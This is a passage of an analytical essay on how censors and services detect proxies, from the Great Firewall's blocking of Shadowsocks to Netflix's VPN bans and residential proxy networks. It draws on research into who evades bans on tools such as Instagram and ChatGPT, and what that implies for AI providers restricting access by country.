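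Shadowsocks is an encrypted proxy program. *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks*, by Alice, Bob and colleagues (mostly pseudonyms), cites a 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, 21 percent of whom used it. Its traffic looks random from the first byte, so a censor has no fixed pattern to search for. But complete randomness is itself unusual, because most other traffic does have a pattern. Even an encrypted web connection begins with some readable information.

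Between September 2019 and January 2020, the team connected from China to its own Shadowsocks servers abroad. These and some later tests drew 51,837 probes from 12,300 IP addresses. A server that nobody had contacted received no probes, so the firewall was responding to traffic it had seen rather than scanning the internet at large.

To find out what triggered the probes, the researchers sent random data to servers that weren't running Shadowsocks. A single packet could be enough to trigger one. Length and randomness both affected whether the firewall later copied a packet. Nearly all the copied packets were between 160 and 700 bytes long. On a scale where 8 is perfectly random, a packet scoring 7.2 was almost four times as likely to be copied as one scoring 3.

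Many of the probes replayed the first packet of a real connection, either exactly or with a few bytes changed. A server with no protection against replays would accept the packet, fetch the same web page again and send back a large encrypted reply. The firewall couldn't read the reply, but receiving one was strong evidence of a proxy. Other probes contained random data of particular lengths. Some versions of Shadowsocks waited when a message was too short and closed the connection when it was long enough to fail a security check. Many of the random probes were just above or below the length at which that behaviour changed. The firewall sent certain kinds of probe only after a server had answered earlier ones.

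In a talk on the work by Alice and colleagues, David Fifield called the passive step "guess" and the probe "confirm". If the firewall used the passive test alone, it might block too many innocent servers. Probing every connection that crosses the border might take more probes than the firewall can send, so it uses the guess to narrow down which ones to probe.

What the firewall did with the results is less clear. The researchers used 63 machines in five countries as clients or servers, and the firewall probed many of them intensively but blocked only three. One of the three had been running for about 15 minutes and had received far fewer probes than servers that stayed up. Alice and colleagues offer two explanations. People may decide which suspected servers to block, which would fit the many reports of blocking around political anniversaries and party meetings. Or the probes may not have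 worked against the versions of Shadowsocks used in most of the tests, since all three blocked servers ran different ones. But users had reported blocks on the main versions too, so the second explanation can't be complete.

Developers responded by making servers reject copied messages and react identically to every faulty message, so that a probe would reveal nothing. They also changed packet sizes to make the firewall's first guess harder. Copied messages were hard to block because the firewall sometimes waited before sending them. The delays ranged from 0.28 seconds to 570 hours, nearly 24 days, so a server that kept a record of only recent messages could still accept an old one.

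### Blocking without a probe

Wu, Sippe and colleagues report in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* that tools with these defences went unblocked in China from September 2020 until November 6, 2021. The firewall then began to block random-looking connections in real time, and in more than 99 percent of tests it did so before sending any probe.

Wu and colleagues found that the firewall had no description of a proxy to match. It had a list of reasons to let a connection through, and blocked what was left. It looked only at the first packet of data from the user and allowed the connection if any of these held:

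- The packet was not random enough. In random data about half the bits are ones, and the firewall let a packet through if the share was below about 42 percent or above about 58 percent.
- The packet contained enough readable English-style text, judged by three separate rules about where the text was and how much of it there was.
- The packet began like ordinary web traffic, encrypted or not.

This reversed censors' usual practice of blocking only what they have listed. The rules were crude and didn't count Chinese text as readable, for example. But they took little computation to apply, and they detected several popular tools at once.

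After detecting a connection, the firewall blocked further connections from the same user to the same port on the same server for up to three minutes. It applied the rules only to some destinations. In an early report, Anonymous, Bock and colleagues found that the blocking affected connections to servers rented from a few companies, including Vultr, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud's sites in Hong Kong and Singapore. In May 2022, Wu and colleagues sent random data from Beijing to millions of addresses. Of the 5.5 million that gave clear results, 98 percent were unaffected. Within a network, the firewall usually treated a whole range of addresses alike. The affected ranges belonged to companies from which anyone can rent a server to run a proxy. Large content delivery networks, which hold copies of many companies' websites on shared servers, were largely unaffected.

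Even in the affected ranges, the firewall didn't block every suspicious connection. The paper's introduction describes it as monitoring only 26 percent of connections, which a reader could take to mean a quarter of all traffic leaving China. The measurement behind the figure is narrower. At 109,489 affected addresses, the researchers counted how many random-looking connections they could make before a block began. The counts fitted a process in which each such connection has an independent 26.3 percent chance of setting off a block. The chance of avoiding a block through n connections is then

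(1 − 0.263)ⁿ

which is 22 percent for five connections and 5 percent for ten. Someone who uses a proxy all day will soon run into a block, while a program that makes one odd-looking connection will probably be left alone.

Wu and colleagues shared a first countermeasure on January 13, 2022, and by the next day three developers had added it to their software. It altered the start of a connection so that one of the firewall's exemptions applied. It also stopped the firewall from probing the connection, because the probing system used the same exemptions, plus a rule about length. Wu and colleagues called the countermeasure a stopgap that the firewall could defeat fairly easily, but developers reported that it was still working in February 2023. In a later talk with the same title as the paper, Wu said this kind of blocking ended on March 15, 2023.

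### Why a small error rate blocks mostly innocent traffic

Wu and colleagues estimated how often the firewall's rules would block innocent traffic. They applied the rules, without blocking anything, to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, where they expected few proxies. The rules would have blocked about 0.6 percent of the connections. Among these, some opening byte sequences recurred hundreds of thousands of times, which would almost never happen with random proxy traffic, so those connections probably came from ordinary but unfamiliar programs. Campus traffic in Colorado differs from China's international traffic, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often the rules would block innocent connections there.

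A test with an error rate of 0.6 percent can still flag more innocent connections than proxied ones if few connections go to proxies. If, for illustration, 1,000 of every million connections went to proxies and the test detected 95 percent of those, it would flag 950 proxy connections and about 5,990 others (0.6 percent of the remaining 999,000). Only 14 percent of the flagged connections would be going to proxies, and a censor that blocked every flagged connection would block about six innocent ones for each proxied one.

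In general, if a fraction p of connections are proxied, and the test detects a fraction d of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of flagged connections that really are proxied is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the proportion depends heavily on f. In the example, raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent barely changes the proportion, while halving the false alarms nearly doubles it.

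A second test can raise the proportion much more. Suppose the censor probes the servers behind all 6,944 flagged connections, and the probe confirms 90 percent of the proxied connections and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the others. The censor would then block 855 proxied connections and about 60 innocent ones, so 93 percent of the blocks would be correct. The table compares this with the two limits that the 2021 system used. The data-centre row assumes that 800 of the 1,000 proxied connections go to ranges that receive a total of only 50,000 connections.

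| What the censor blocks (illustrative) | Proxied connections blocked | Innocent connections blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the first test flags | 950 | 5,994 | 14% |
| Only what a probe confirms | 855 | 60 | 93% |
| Flagged connections to certain data centres | 760 | 295 | 72% |
| A random 26.3% of flagged connections | 250 | 1,576 | 14% |

Probing a suspected proxy helps only if the probe and the passive test make different mistakes. The probe also has to keep working, and by 2021 it could no longer identify many circumvention tools. Wu and colleagues think this is partly why the firewall turned to purely passive blocking.

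The firewall had no reliable second test, so concentrating on data centres was a sensible substitute. People often rent servers there to run proxies, which made a flagged connection more likely to be a proxy, and the crude rules did not apply to most of the internet. A user could escape by finding a server elsewhere, but the blocking would remain largely effective unless many people moved at once, and most of them would probably rent from a similar company.

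Random selection cuts the number of innocent connections blocked by about three-quarters, but it cuts the number of proxied ones equally, so the share of blocked connections that are innocent stays the same. The three-minute block partly makes up for the proxied connections that selection misses, because proxy users tend to connect to the same server repeatedly. Wu and colleagues suggest that selection also saved computing power, since the firewall needed to examine only a quarter of the connections to these ranges. They are guessing that the censor wanted to save computing power and reduce false alarms, though the second motive fits the censor's care to exempt ordinary web traffic.

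An AI provider looking for relay accounts has the same problem with rare targets. If one account in a thousand belonged to a relay and the provider's test had the error rates in the first row, closing every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers. The provider has better evidence for a second test, including payment records and the text of many requests from the same account, and it can also ask the customer for identification. But a probe barely affects the owner of an innocent server, whereas an identity check inconveniences every honest customer who has to complete it, and some will leave.

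### Domain fronting

Some circumvention tools are designed so that blocking them risks blocking websites the censor wants to permit. *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (Fifield, Lan and colleagues, 2015) describes one such method, in which a forbidden service shares a hosting company with permitted websites. A secure web request normally names its destination more than once. The censor can see one name when the connection opens, while the hosting company uses another, encrypted name to route the request. In domain fronting, the visible name belongs to a permitted site and the encrypted one to the forbidden service.

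The censor can't tell these requests from ordinary visits to the permitted site, so it has to let them through or block the site for everyone. If the tool can use any site on a large content delivery network as cover, the censor may have to block the whole network to stop it. By 2015 Tor and two other circumvention systems, Lantern and Psiphon, were using the method to connect thousands of people a day. Users didn't need a secret address, because the censor could know where the traffic was going and still be reluctant to block it.

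By September 2014, China had blocked nearly all of Google's services, despite their many ordinary uses. From that month, Ensafi and colleagues recorded probes that tested whether a server would pass a request on to proxies hosted by Google. These probes would have helped China find any Google servers it had missed.

Domain fronting also depends on the hosting company, which has to deliver requests whose visible and hidden names don't match. Many content delivery networks later began to reject these requests. When a company does this, the proxy stops working, and the censor no longer has to choose between allowing it and blocking thousands of businesses. The company has a motive to reject the requests because its paying customers would suffer if a censor blocked the whole network. The developers of a circumvention tool have little power to stop the company.

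The method still has uses. Chen and colleagues list it among the ways Snowflake's users can reach the broker that assigns them a proxy. But a tool that relies on it needs at least one large company willing to carry the traffic. An AI relay is in a worse position because the company that has to carry its requests is also trying to exclude it.

### Censors that accept more damage

Collateral damage limits blocking only as far as the censor cares about it. Wendzel and colleagues write that a censor has to balance two errors, blocking what it meant to allow and missing what it meant to block, and that it also risks damaging its reputation. Most censors therefore avoid cutting off all traffic, but a 2023 study of 70 countries cited by Wendzel and colleagues found that several still shut down the internet completely.

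Iran and Russia have gone further than China's 2021 system did. Chen and colleagues cite Iran's efforts to build a national intranet and Russia's willingness to block large parts of the network infrastructure. A national intranet could make aggressive blocking less disruptive, since domestic services could keep running while the state cuts foreign connections. A government with such an intranet might choose the first row of the illustrative table and accept six wrong blocks for each correct one.

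Accepting more false alarms helps a censor only if its test still flags the proxies. Iran was reportedly blocking and slowing fully encrypted proxies in 2022 and 2023. Wu and colleagues hadn't designed their countermeasures for Iran, but developers said they worked there. After turning on a new disguise in November 2022, one service went, by its own count, from being completely blocked to serving 850,000 Iranian users a day. A disguise that passes the test works no matter how many false alarms the censor accepts, until the censor stops testing and blocks whole networks.

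How much damage a state accepts can also change from month to month. China's real-time blocking began two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee in November 2021. According to Wu's timeline, it ended two days after a political session that ran from March 5 to 13, 2023, and a separate campaign against tools that imitate secure web traffic began on October 5, 2022, shortly before a party congress. These few dates can't prove that politics set the schedule, and the blocking that began in 2021 lasted through 16 months of mostly ordinary politics. But they are a reason not to assume that a censor's restraint in a quiet period will last.

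## Who gets around a ban, from VPNs in China to ChatGPT in Italy

A tool that the Great Firewall can't detect is useful only to people who want to get past it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment that gave away a circumvention tool to find out how many people in China do. The paper cites an estimate that about 3 percent of China's internet users regularly bought such tools, which cost up to $25 a month and were sometimes free. Either the inconvenience put everyone else off, or most people had little interest in what the firewall blocked.

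### Free access for students in Beijing

In November 2015, the two economists recruited 1,807 students from two universities in Beijing, most of them from one of the top-ranked in the country. Of these students, 331 already used a circumvention tool. The economists gave a random two-thirds of the other 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market, which took less than a minute to set up.

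Only 55 percent of the students who received the subscription and nothing else activated it, despite repeated reminders. In contrast, 86 percent of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service in the same way activated it within a week, so the low rate wasn't simply due to students ignoring free offers. Of those who activated the circumvention tool, 27 percent did not become active users, which left about 40 percent of the group as active users. Fewer than one in twenty of these visited foreign news sites more than twice a week, so regular readers of foreign news made up at most about 2 percent of the group.

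The tool recorded which foreign sites each student visited, as its user agreement disclosed. Active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, including 17.5 minutes on Google's services, 9 on YouTube, 8 on Facebook and 7 on Twitter. They rarely used the tool to read the news.

Some students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months they got newsletters about blocked websites, which had little effect. Over the next two months they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding the answer on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool went from almost no time on that site to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Encouragement also raised the activation rate by 14 percentage points.

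The encouragement also made students willing to pay more for access. Chen and Yang used a procedure that gives people a reason to honestly name the most they would pay, and encouraged students raised that price by $1.05 a month, or 34 percent. When the free subscriptions ran out in 2017, the researchers offered renewals at $4.50 a month. About 23 percent of the encouraged students with access renewed, or 52 percent including those who said they would buy a different tool. Nearly 21 percent of the students who had received access without encouragement intended to keep it, although almost none of them had been reading foreign news.

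Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. They doubt that fear was the main obstacle, since a few dollars would hardly have overcome it. But the students knew that the tool was logging their visits, and those who were most afraid may never have activated it. Encryption also hid what students read on Google, Facebook or Twitter, so the researchers may have missed some political reading. Students at a leading university are also unusual. At the top-ranked university, 22 percent already had a circumvention tool before the experiment, compared with 3.4 percent at the other university.

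### When China blocked Instagram

People behave differently when a censor takes away something they already use. China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a 2018 study, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts collected Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China. Anyone posting from there after the block needed a VPN or a similar tool, so the researchers could count people who evaded the block without asking them.

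Their sample contained an average of 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards, or 53 percent of the earlier number. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. According to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, users of one discussion forum at one point posted several new VPN tutorials every minute.

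The VPNs also gave access to sites that China had blocked years before. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600 percent on the day of the block. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but within a day or so they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users.

Hobbs and Roberts estimated that between 8 and 16 million people got past the firewall to stay on Instagram. That total is much less certain than the fall in their sample. Few people tag their posts with a location, and the estimate depends on guesses about how many do and how often users post. Some of those who stayed must already have had a VPN, though the surge in downloads suggests that many did not.

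Roberts describes censorship more broadly as friction. Slow connections and the need to install a VPN leave a website reachable but add time and expense, so people with only a mild interest give up. The Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship software, says people sometimes become "sufficiently motivated" to make the effort. The Instagram block motivated people in this way because they knew what they had lost, unlike the Beijing students, who had never been in the habit of reading the *New York Times*. Users who stayed on Instagram after the block had been getting more likes and comments beforehand than those who left.

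Hobbs and Roberts expect this reaction when a block is sudden, when people can't easily replace what was blocked, and when they are unlikely to be punished for evading it. China had slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely, which may have given users time to gradually stop using it. A crisis can also lead people to bypass the firewall, as Chang, Hobbs and Roberts found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (2022).

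People miss an AI service less if it was never offered in their country. OpenAI's July 2024 cut-off was closer to the Instagram case, because developers in China had already built products on its models and lost access at short notice. But evasion right after a block may not last. Within a few months of the Instagram block, VPN companies reported disruption and their customers found it harder to connect.

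### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, citing privacy concerns, and the service returned on April 28. OpenAI carried out the block by geoblocking visitors from Italy, so a VPN could get around it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared how the output of 1,786 programmers in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France changed after Italy banned ChatGPT. They used public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

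That figure covers only software releases, which are finished versions published for others to install. A programmer who listed an employer or other organisation had about a 2.4 percent chance of making a release on a given day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of these programmers' output showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no organisation.

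The economists also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the ban. They used the pattern in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without it. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than estimated on the first working day, then fell back over the next three. The points are on a scale whose top is the busiest day in the period, so they don't measure the share of all Italian searches that were about VPNs.

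The evidence from Tor is weaker. Use of Tor's publicly listed entry servers hardly changed, while use of bridges rose by roughly 10 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges to reduce the chance that ChatGPT would block them. But ChatGPT would have received the address of the last Tor server in the chain whether or not the user connected through a bridge, so the ban doesn't easily explain the rise.

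Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced the earlier paper. It covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and found that the ban had no significant effect on overall output, though Italians became slightly less likely to close issues (reported bugs and open tasks). Less experienced programmers (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) got more done. For the first two working days they were about 10 percent more likely to record any output, and other people accepted more of the changes they proposed.

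A possible reason is that ChatGPT's code in early 2023 often contained mistakes that beginners failed to spot. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, reported the opposite result, an 8.7 percent fall in productivity among users in Italy. It also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level afterward.

None of these studies had data on which programmers used ChatGPT or which of them got around the ban. If many got around it, the measured effect of losing ChatGPT is too small. GitHub's AI coding assistant also kept working, so programmers could still get AI help. The search data are good evidence that Italians became interested in VPNs within days of the ban, but they don't show how many used one to reach ChatGPT.

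The results are also a poor guide to what a ban would do today. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best closed models (those available only through their provider) can now handle tasks that take 8 to 12 hours. A programmer who hands over that much work has far more reason to look for a way around a block than an Italian had in April 2023.

### ChatGPT in scientific papers

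Programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks, but researchers in China have never had official access. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the wording of those researchers' papers. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The team took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication, in fields from biology and medicine to physics and computing.

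By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. The classifier's mistakes don't explain the gap. Among biology and medicine preprints from before ChatGPT's release, it wrongly flagged 2.4 percent from countries without access and 2.0 percent from countries with it. In the other fields, the error rate was lower for countries without access.

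Bao and colleagues conclude that restricting ChatGPT by country was ineffective in science, but they can't observe how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had allowed it. Scientists who have to publish in English as a second language gain more from a tool that polishes their English. To allow for this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 percentage points higher where OpenAI gave no access. The restriction is therefore less likely to have had a large effect, assuming that scientists in countries such as China and South Korea would otherwise have wanted ChatGPT about equally.

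Timing is also a problem, because the gap appeared only once other chatbots were available. For roughly the first ten weeks after its release, ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, so any AI polishing was almost certainly done with it. The study found no significant difference in that period between countries with and without access, but there was hardly any use to compare. Judging by the regression results, the classifier flagged roughly 3 percent of the biology and medicine preprints, barely more than its error rate. Bao and colleagues argue that the other chatbots don't affect the comparison much, because most had similar country restrictions and the first major Chinese one opened to the general public only at the end of August 2023.

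The classifier also doesn't show how a scientist reached ChatGPT. An abstract would look the same whether its author used a VPN, bought an account or sent the draft to a colleague abroad. The classifier misses any use that leaves no trace in an abstract, so if scientists in countries with access used ChatGPT mainly for programming, the study would understate their use.

The preprints run only to March 2024, before OpenAI's cut-off that July, so they show what happened when the main obstacle was opening an account, which required a phone number and a network address in a permitted country. Zhang and colleagues found 187 papers that had relied on relays, which is later evidence that scientists still want restricted models.

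### What Singapore's figures can show

A provider can count use of its own model, which avoids having to guess from vocabulary. Anthropic publishes an index of Claude use by country, and in September 2025 it put Singapore at 4.6. The index is

(country's share of Claude.ai use) ÷ (country's share of the world's working-age population)

so Singapore was using Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict. VPN users in China could be inflating that figure.

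Even light use of Claude in China could noticeably raise Singapore's usage index. China has more than 200 times as many people of working age as Singapore. If people in China used Claude at one two-hundredth of the world average rate, and all of them appeared to be in Singapore, they would add about one point to Singapore's index. This assumes that Anthropic locates users by network address and doesn't filter out VPN servers.

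But Singapore is also rich, and rich countries use Claude more. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per head tends to have a 0.7 percent higher index. Singapore's GDP per head is about two-thirds higher than Canada's, so on this pattern its index would be about 43 percent higher than Canada's 2.9, or about 4.1. Income could therefore explain most of the difference between the two countries without any hidden users.

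Tarre (2026), in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*, reported in July that Australia had moved into first place, ahead of Singapore, with more than six times the usage expected for its population. A wealthy, English-speaking country can evidently have a high figure without large numbers of disguised users from elsewhere.

The index also covers only Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, so it would miss a relay that used the API. And it can't distinguish people in China from staff at Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, whom Anthropic's ownership rule may exclude even though they are in Singapore. Daily figures would reveal more, because a drop in Singapore's use during the mainland's week-long holiday in early October, when Singapore is at work, would be hard to explain without users in China.

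### Why not download a model instead?

Instagram's users had no good substitute, but a developer in China can use an open-weight model instead of a restricted one. Anyone can download open-weight models because their makers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and several of the best are Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how good a substitute open-weight models are for closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he took its score on an index that combines many tests and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and by this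 measure it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Many people presumably don't think it worth paying a relay to avoid a wait of only three months. But the lag depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found about twice that gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions aren't openly available. Developers may be tuning open models to do well on familiar tests, which would make the models look like better substitutes than they are. Even a small difference can matter for long programming jobs, because an early mistake may spoil hours of work.

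A model that is free to download can still cost money to run. An earlier model in the same series, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. Most people who use a model this large therefore pay a company to run it for them.

That makes price part of the explanation. Willison reports that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, which should draw customers away from Claude. But Chinese relays advertise a tenth of the official price. At that rate, Opus 5.5 would cost a fifth as much as Kimi does from Moonshot, assuming the customer really gets Opus. Some customers may therefore want restricted models because they are cheap, and this demand could shrink if relays had to charge more, even if no open-weight model improved.

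Habit probably plays a part too. A team that has built its tools and prompts around Claude has to retest everything before switching. A company engaged in distillation has a particular reason to want the strongest model available, because its own model would improve less from training on the outputs of one it can already download.

If the gap in quality between closed and open-weight models drives demand for relays, interest in them should fall when a strong open-weight model comes out and rise again when a closed model pulls ahead. If price drives demand, interest should rise when relays offer larger discounts. Neither the language of scientific papers nor the number of searches for VPNs can distinguish between these explanations.

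### Wanting the news and needing a tool

Without encouragement, the Beijing students used the circumvention tool for Google and hardly ever for foreign news. Google has many uses besides work, but a student who can't find a paper or a map notices immediately, while someone who never sees a censored article may not know it exists.

Friction should therefore work less well against AI models than against news. A programmer can see within an hour whether a model helps, and if it does, it helps every working day and may be worth far more than access costs. Colleagues and competitors who use it add to the pressure to get access. The estimate that 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly bought circumvention tools is probably too low a forecast for people who write software for a living, and the 22 percent figure for Chinese preprints is probably too high for everybody else.

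An employer can make its staff more or less likely to get around a ban. It may pay for access and have someone set it up for everyone, so that each person doesn't have to decide whether it's worth the trouble. But Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. A large company also has more to lose from breaking a provider's rules than a student does from reading a foreign newspaper.

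People who want a tool for work are also more willing to switch to a substitute. Somebody who wants foreign reporting on Chinese politics can't get it from a Chinese newspaper, while a programmer mostly wants working code and has little reason to care which company's model wrote it. Restricted AI models are therefore likely to attract a larger share of their potential users than censored news did, but a provider could quickly lose many of those users to a legal model that did the same job at a similar price.

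## How streaming services detect VPNs and shared accounts

Netflix blocks VPN users at its own servers, as AI providers do, and it can check their accounts as well as their IP addresses. In that respect, it is a closer precedent for AI than the Great Firewall. Netflix also had a reason to be lenient, because the people it was supposed to block were paying customers.

### Why Netflix tolerated VPNs until 2016

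Film studios license films country by country, so Netflix's catalogue varied between countries, and for years much of the world had no Netflix. In *The Proxy Wars*, the media scholar Ramon Lobato recounts how several hundred thousand Australians subscribed to the US service between 2010 and 2015, using VPNs and false American addresses. Netflix's terms forbade this, but the extra subscribers helped its US figures and share price, and the company did little to stop them.

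The studios objected because a Canadian broadcaster would pay less for exclusive rights to a film that Canadians could already watch on the US version of Netflix. In emails that later leaked, people at Sony Pictures called Netflix's location checks "very leaky". Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, said in April 2015 that VPN use was very hard to detect and predicted that the problem would disappear once Netflix served every country.

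Netflix announced its crackdown on VPNs in January 2016, a week after expanding to 190 countries. Fullagar's *Evolving Proxy Detection as a Global Service* gave territorial licences as the reason. Lobato thinks Netflix chose the timing carefully. An Australian who lost the US catalogue could by then subscribe to the Australian one, so Netflix risked much less revenue than it would have a few years earlier.

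### A list of VPN addresses

Netflix compiled a growing list of addresses it associated with VPN services and refused to play films for anyone connecting from them. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial VPN, so its servers should have been easier to find and list than Tor's bridges. Blocking one address could also stop many people, since a VPN company routes many customers through each server.

For a few weeks, most VPNs kept working. By the end of February, users in Australia and several European countries reported that Netflix had locked them out, according to Fortune's *Netflix is now successfully blocking people from bypassing region settings* (2016). VPN companies could switch to new IP addresses or sell a customer a dedicated one. When Lobato and a colleague tested a range of cheaper unblocking services that year, most could still reach the US catalogue, but few did so consistently.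 Several of these companies closed or switched to selling VPNs.

Sellers of unblocking services also had trouble getting paid. Fortune (2016) reported in February that PayPal had stopped processing payments for a Canadian service. Chinese relays that take local currency are less exposed to such decisions by American payment companies.

Within weeks, the change affected members who didn't use proxies, although Fullagar had been confident it would not. On March 1, in *Netflix VPN Detection Issues*, Stephens (2016) told other operators on the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list that Netflix had mistaken several large residential communities his company served for a VPN and blocked them. In another message to the list, an operator described an account that Netflix blocked while a different account worked on the same addresses. If that informal test was sound, Netflix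 was also judging accounts by how people used them.

Few sites across the web seem to block whole countries. Afroz and colleagues confidently attributed blocking to a site's own server for only about 0.2 percent of the addresses they tested, both for Pakistan and for Africa, though that was a deliberate underestimate. Sites can block Tor users more easily than Netflix could block VPN users, because the Tor Project publishes the addresses of its ordinary servers.

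### When Netflix blocked people at home

Some VPN sellers responded to Netflix's list with residential proxies, which send a customer's traffic through a home internet connection so that it looks like an ordinary household's. In August 2021 Netflix began blocking home IP addresses as well, and people who had never used a VPN found titles missing.

Nobody outside Netflix knows how many subscribers the new block affected. One VPN company put the number at hundreds of thousands, but it had an obvious interest in a large figure, and the news site TorrentFreak, quoted in Slashdot's *Netflix Intensifies 'VPN Ban' and Targets Residential IP-Addresses Too*, couldn't verify the claim. Two other VPN companies said they had found a way around the block within a day.

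Honest customers who were blocked could wait much longer to regain access. Netflix advised them to contact their internet provider, according to TechRadar's *Netflix blocks residential IP addresses during its latest VPN crackdown*. *The great Netflix vpn debacle!*, a discussion begun by Alcock (2021), shows that the providers often didn't know whom to contact either. One operator reported that Netflix, Hulu, HBO, Amazon and Disney were all rejecting the same ranges of addresses, some of which customers had used for years without trouble. He suspected that the companies were buying the same faulty list. More than two weeks after the discussion began, Netflix and Hulu had responded to him but HBO had not.

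Another participant blamed the sharing of one address among several customers, which internet providers adopted when addresses ran short. On such a network, one household running a proxy could get its neighbours blocked. Neither explanation was confirmed in the discussion, and the problem continued after the 2021 episode. In June 2024 an internet provider complained in RIPE's *IP Range Flagged as VPN/Proxy by Amazon Prime Video/Disney+/Netflix* that streaming services had flagged a range of 1,024 addresses on which it had found no VPN or proxy.

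Netflix did limit the harm from its mistakes. Since 2020 it had let people on suspected VPNs watch its own productions, which it could show without a studio's permission, and had hidden only its other titles.

### How home connections end up for sale

Netflix can detect VPNs with a list of data-centre addresses because hardly anyone watches television from a data centre. *Free Proxies Unmasked* (2024) notes that traffic from a home address looks more legitimate, and cites research by Chiapponi and colleagues finding that bot detectors can't rely on the reputation of a residential address. If Netflix lists a home address, it faces the same base-rate problem as the Great Firewall, because most of the traffic from it may come from the family who live there.

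Proxy companies get home connections by paying app developers to include their software in unrelated apps, or by offering people money for their "unused bandwidth". Maynard Koch, a network researcher in Dresden, told iTnews (*AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*) that some free VPNs mention the arrangement in their terms of service, which lets the proxy company call its supply ethical even though few users understand what they agreed to. Criminals also install proxy software without the owner's consent, either by loading it onto television boxes before they are sold or by infecting devices later. Krebs on Security's *Aisuru Botnet Shifts from DDoS to Residential Proxies* (2025) reported that the operators of one network of hijacked devices had started renting out hundreds of thousands of them to proxy services.

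The customer normally connects to a gateway, which routes the traffic through a home device it picks, so the customer doesn't choose or see the address the website receives. To find these addresses, *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) used two commercial services to send requests to web servers that the researchers controlled. About 58.5 million requests arrived from 2,122,255 different addresses. Like the Snowflake count, this figure counts addresses, not homes. A third service turned the researchers away after a strict background check. In China, proxy services more often give customers the home device's address directly, which makes the addresses in their networks easier to list, according to *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026).

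Proxy sellers' own counts of their addresses are unreliable. IPIDEA, a Chinese company that ran one of the largest proxy networks, advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, updated daily, according to The Hacker News (2026). It claimed over a million in Australia and New Zealand. Synthient, a company that tracks proxies, saw 50,902 of IPIDEA's addresses there in a week, about a twentieth of the number claimed, though some devices may have been idle that week.

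### What happened when Google attacked the networks

On January 28, 2026, Google announced that it had acted to take down the web domains of IPIDEA, a residential proxy network, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). In one week that month, Google saw more than 550 hacking groups use IPIDEA's addresses, Help Net Security reported in *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

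After the action, two brands linked to IPIDEA initially lost more than 99.8 percent of their active addresses. But their central servers stayed up, and the network resumed collecting data by contacting those servers without using the lost domains. IPInfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, also found that the pools of IPIDEA's affiliates overlapped by 74 to 88 percent with those of at least 11 other services, so the hijacked devices were still for sale under other names.

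Across all the networks IPInfo tracked, 46 percent of addresses were in more than one company's pool at the same time, and some were in as many as 101. Five of the brands that Google named used the same network operator for their central servers, which suggests a common owner. The number of brands is therefore a poor estimate of the number of independent sellers.

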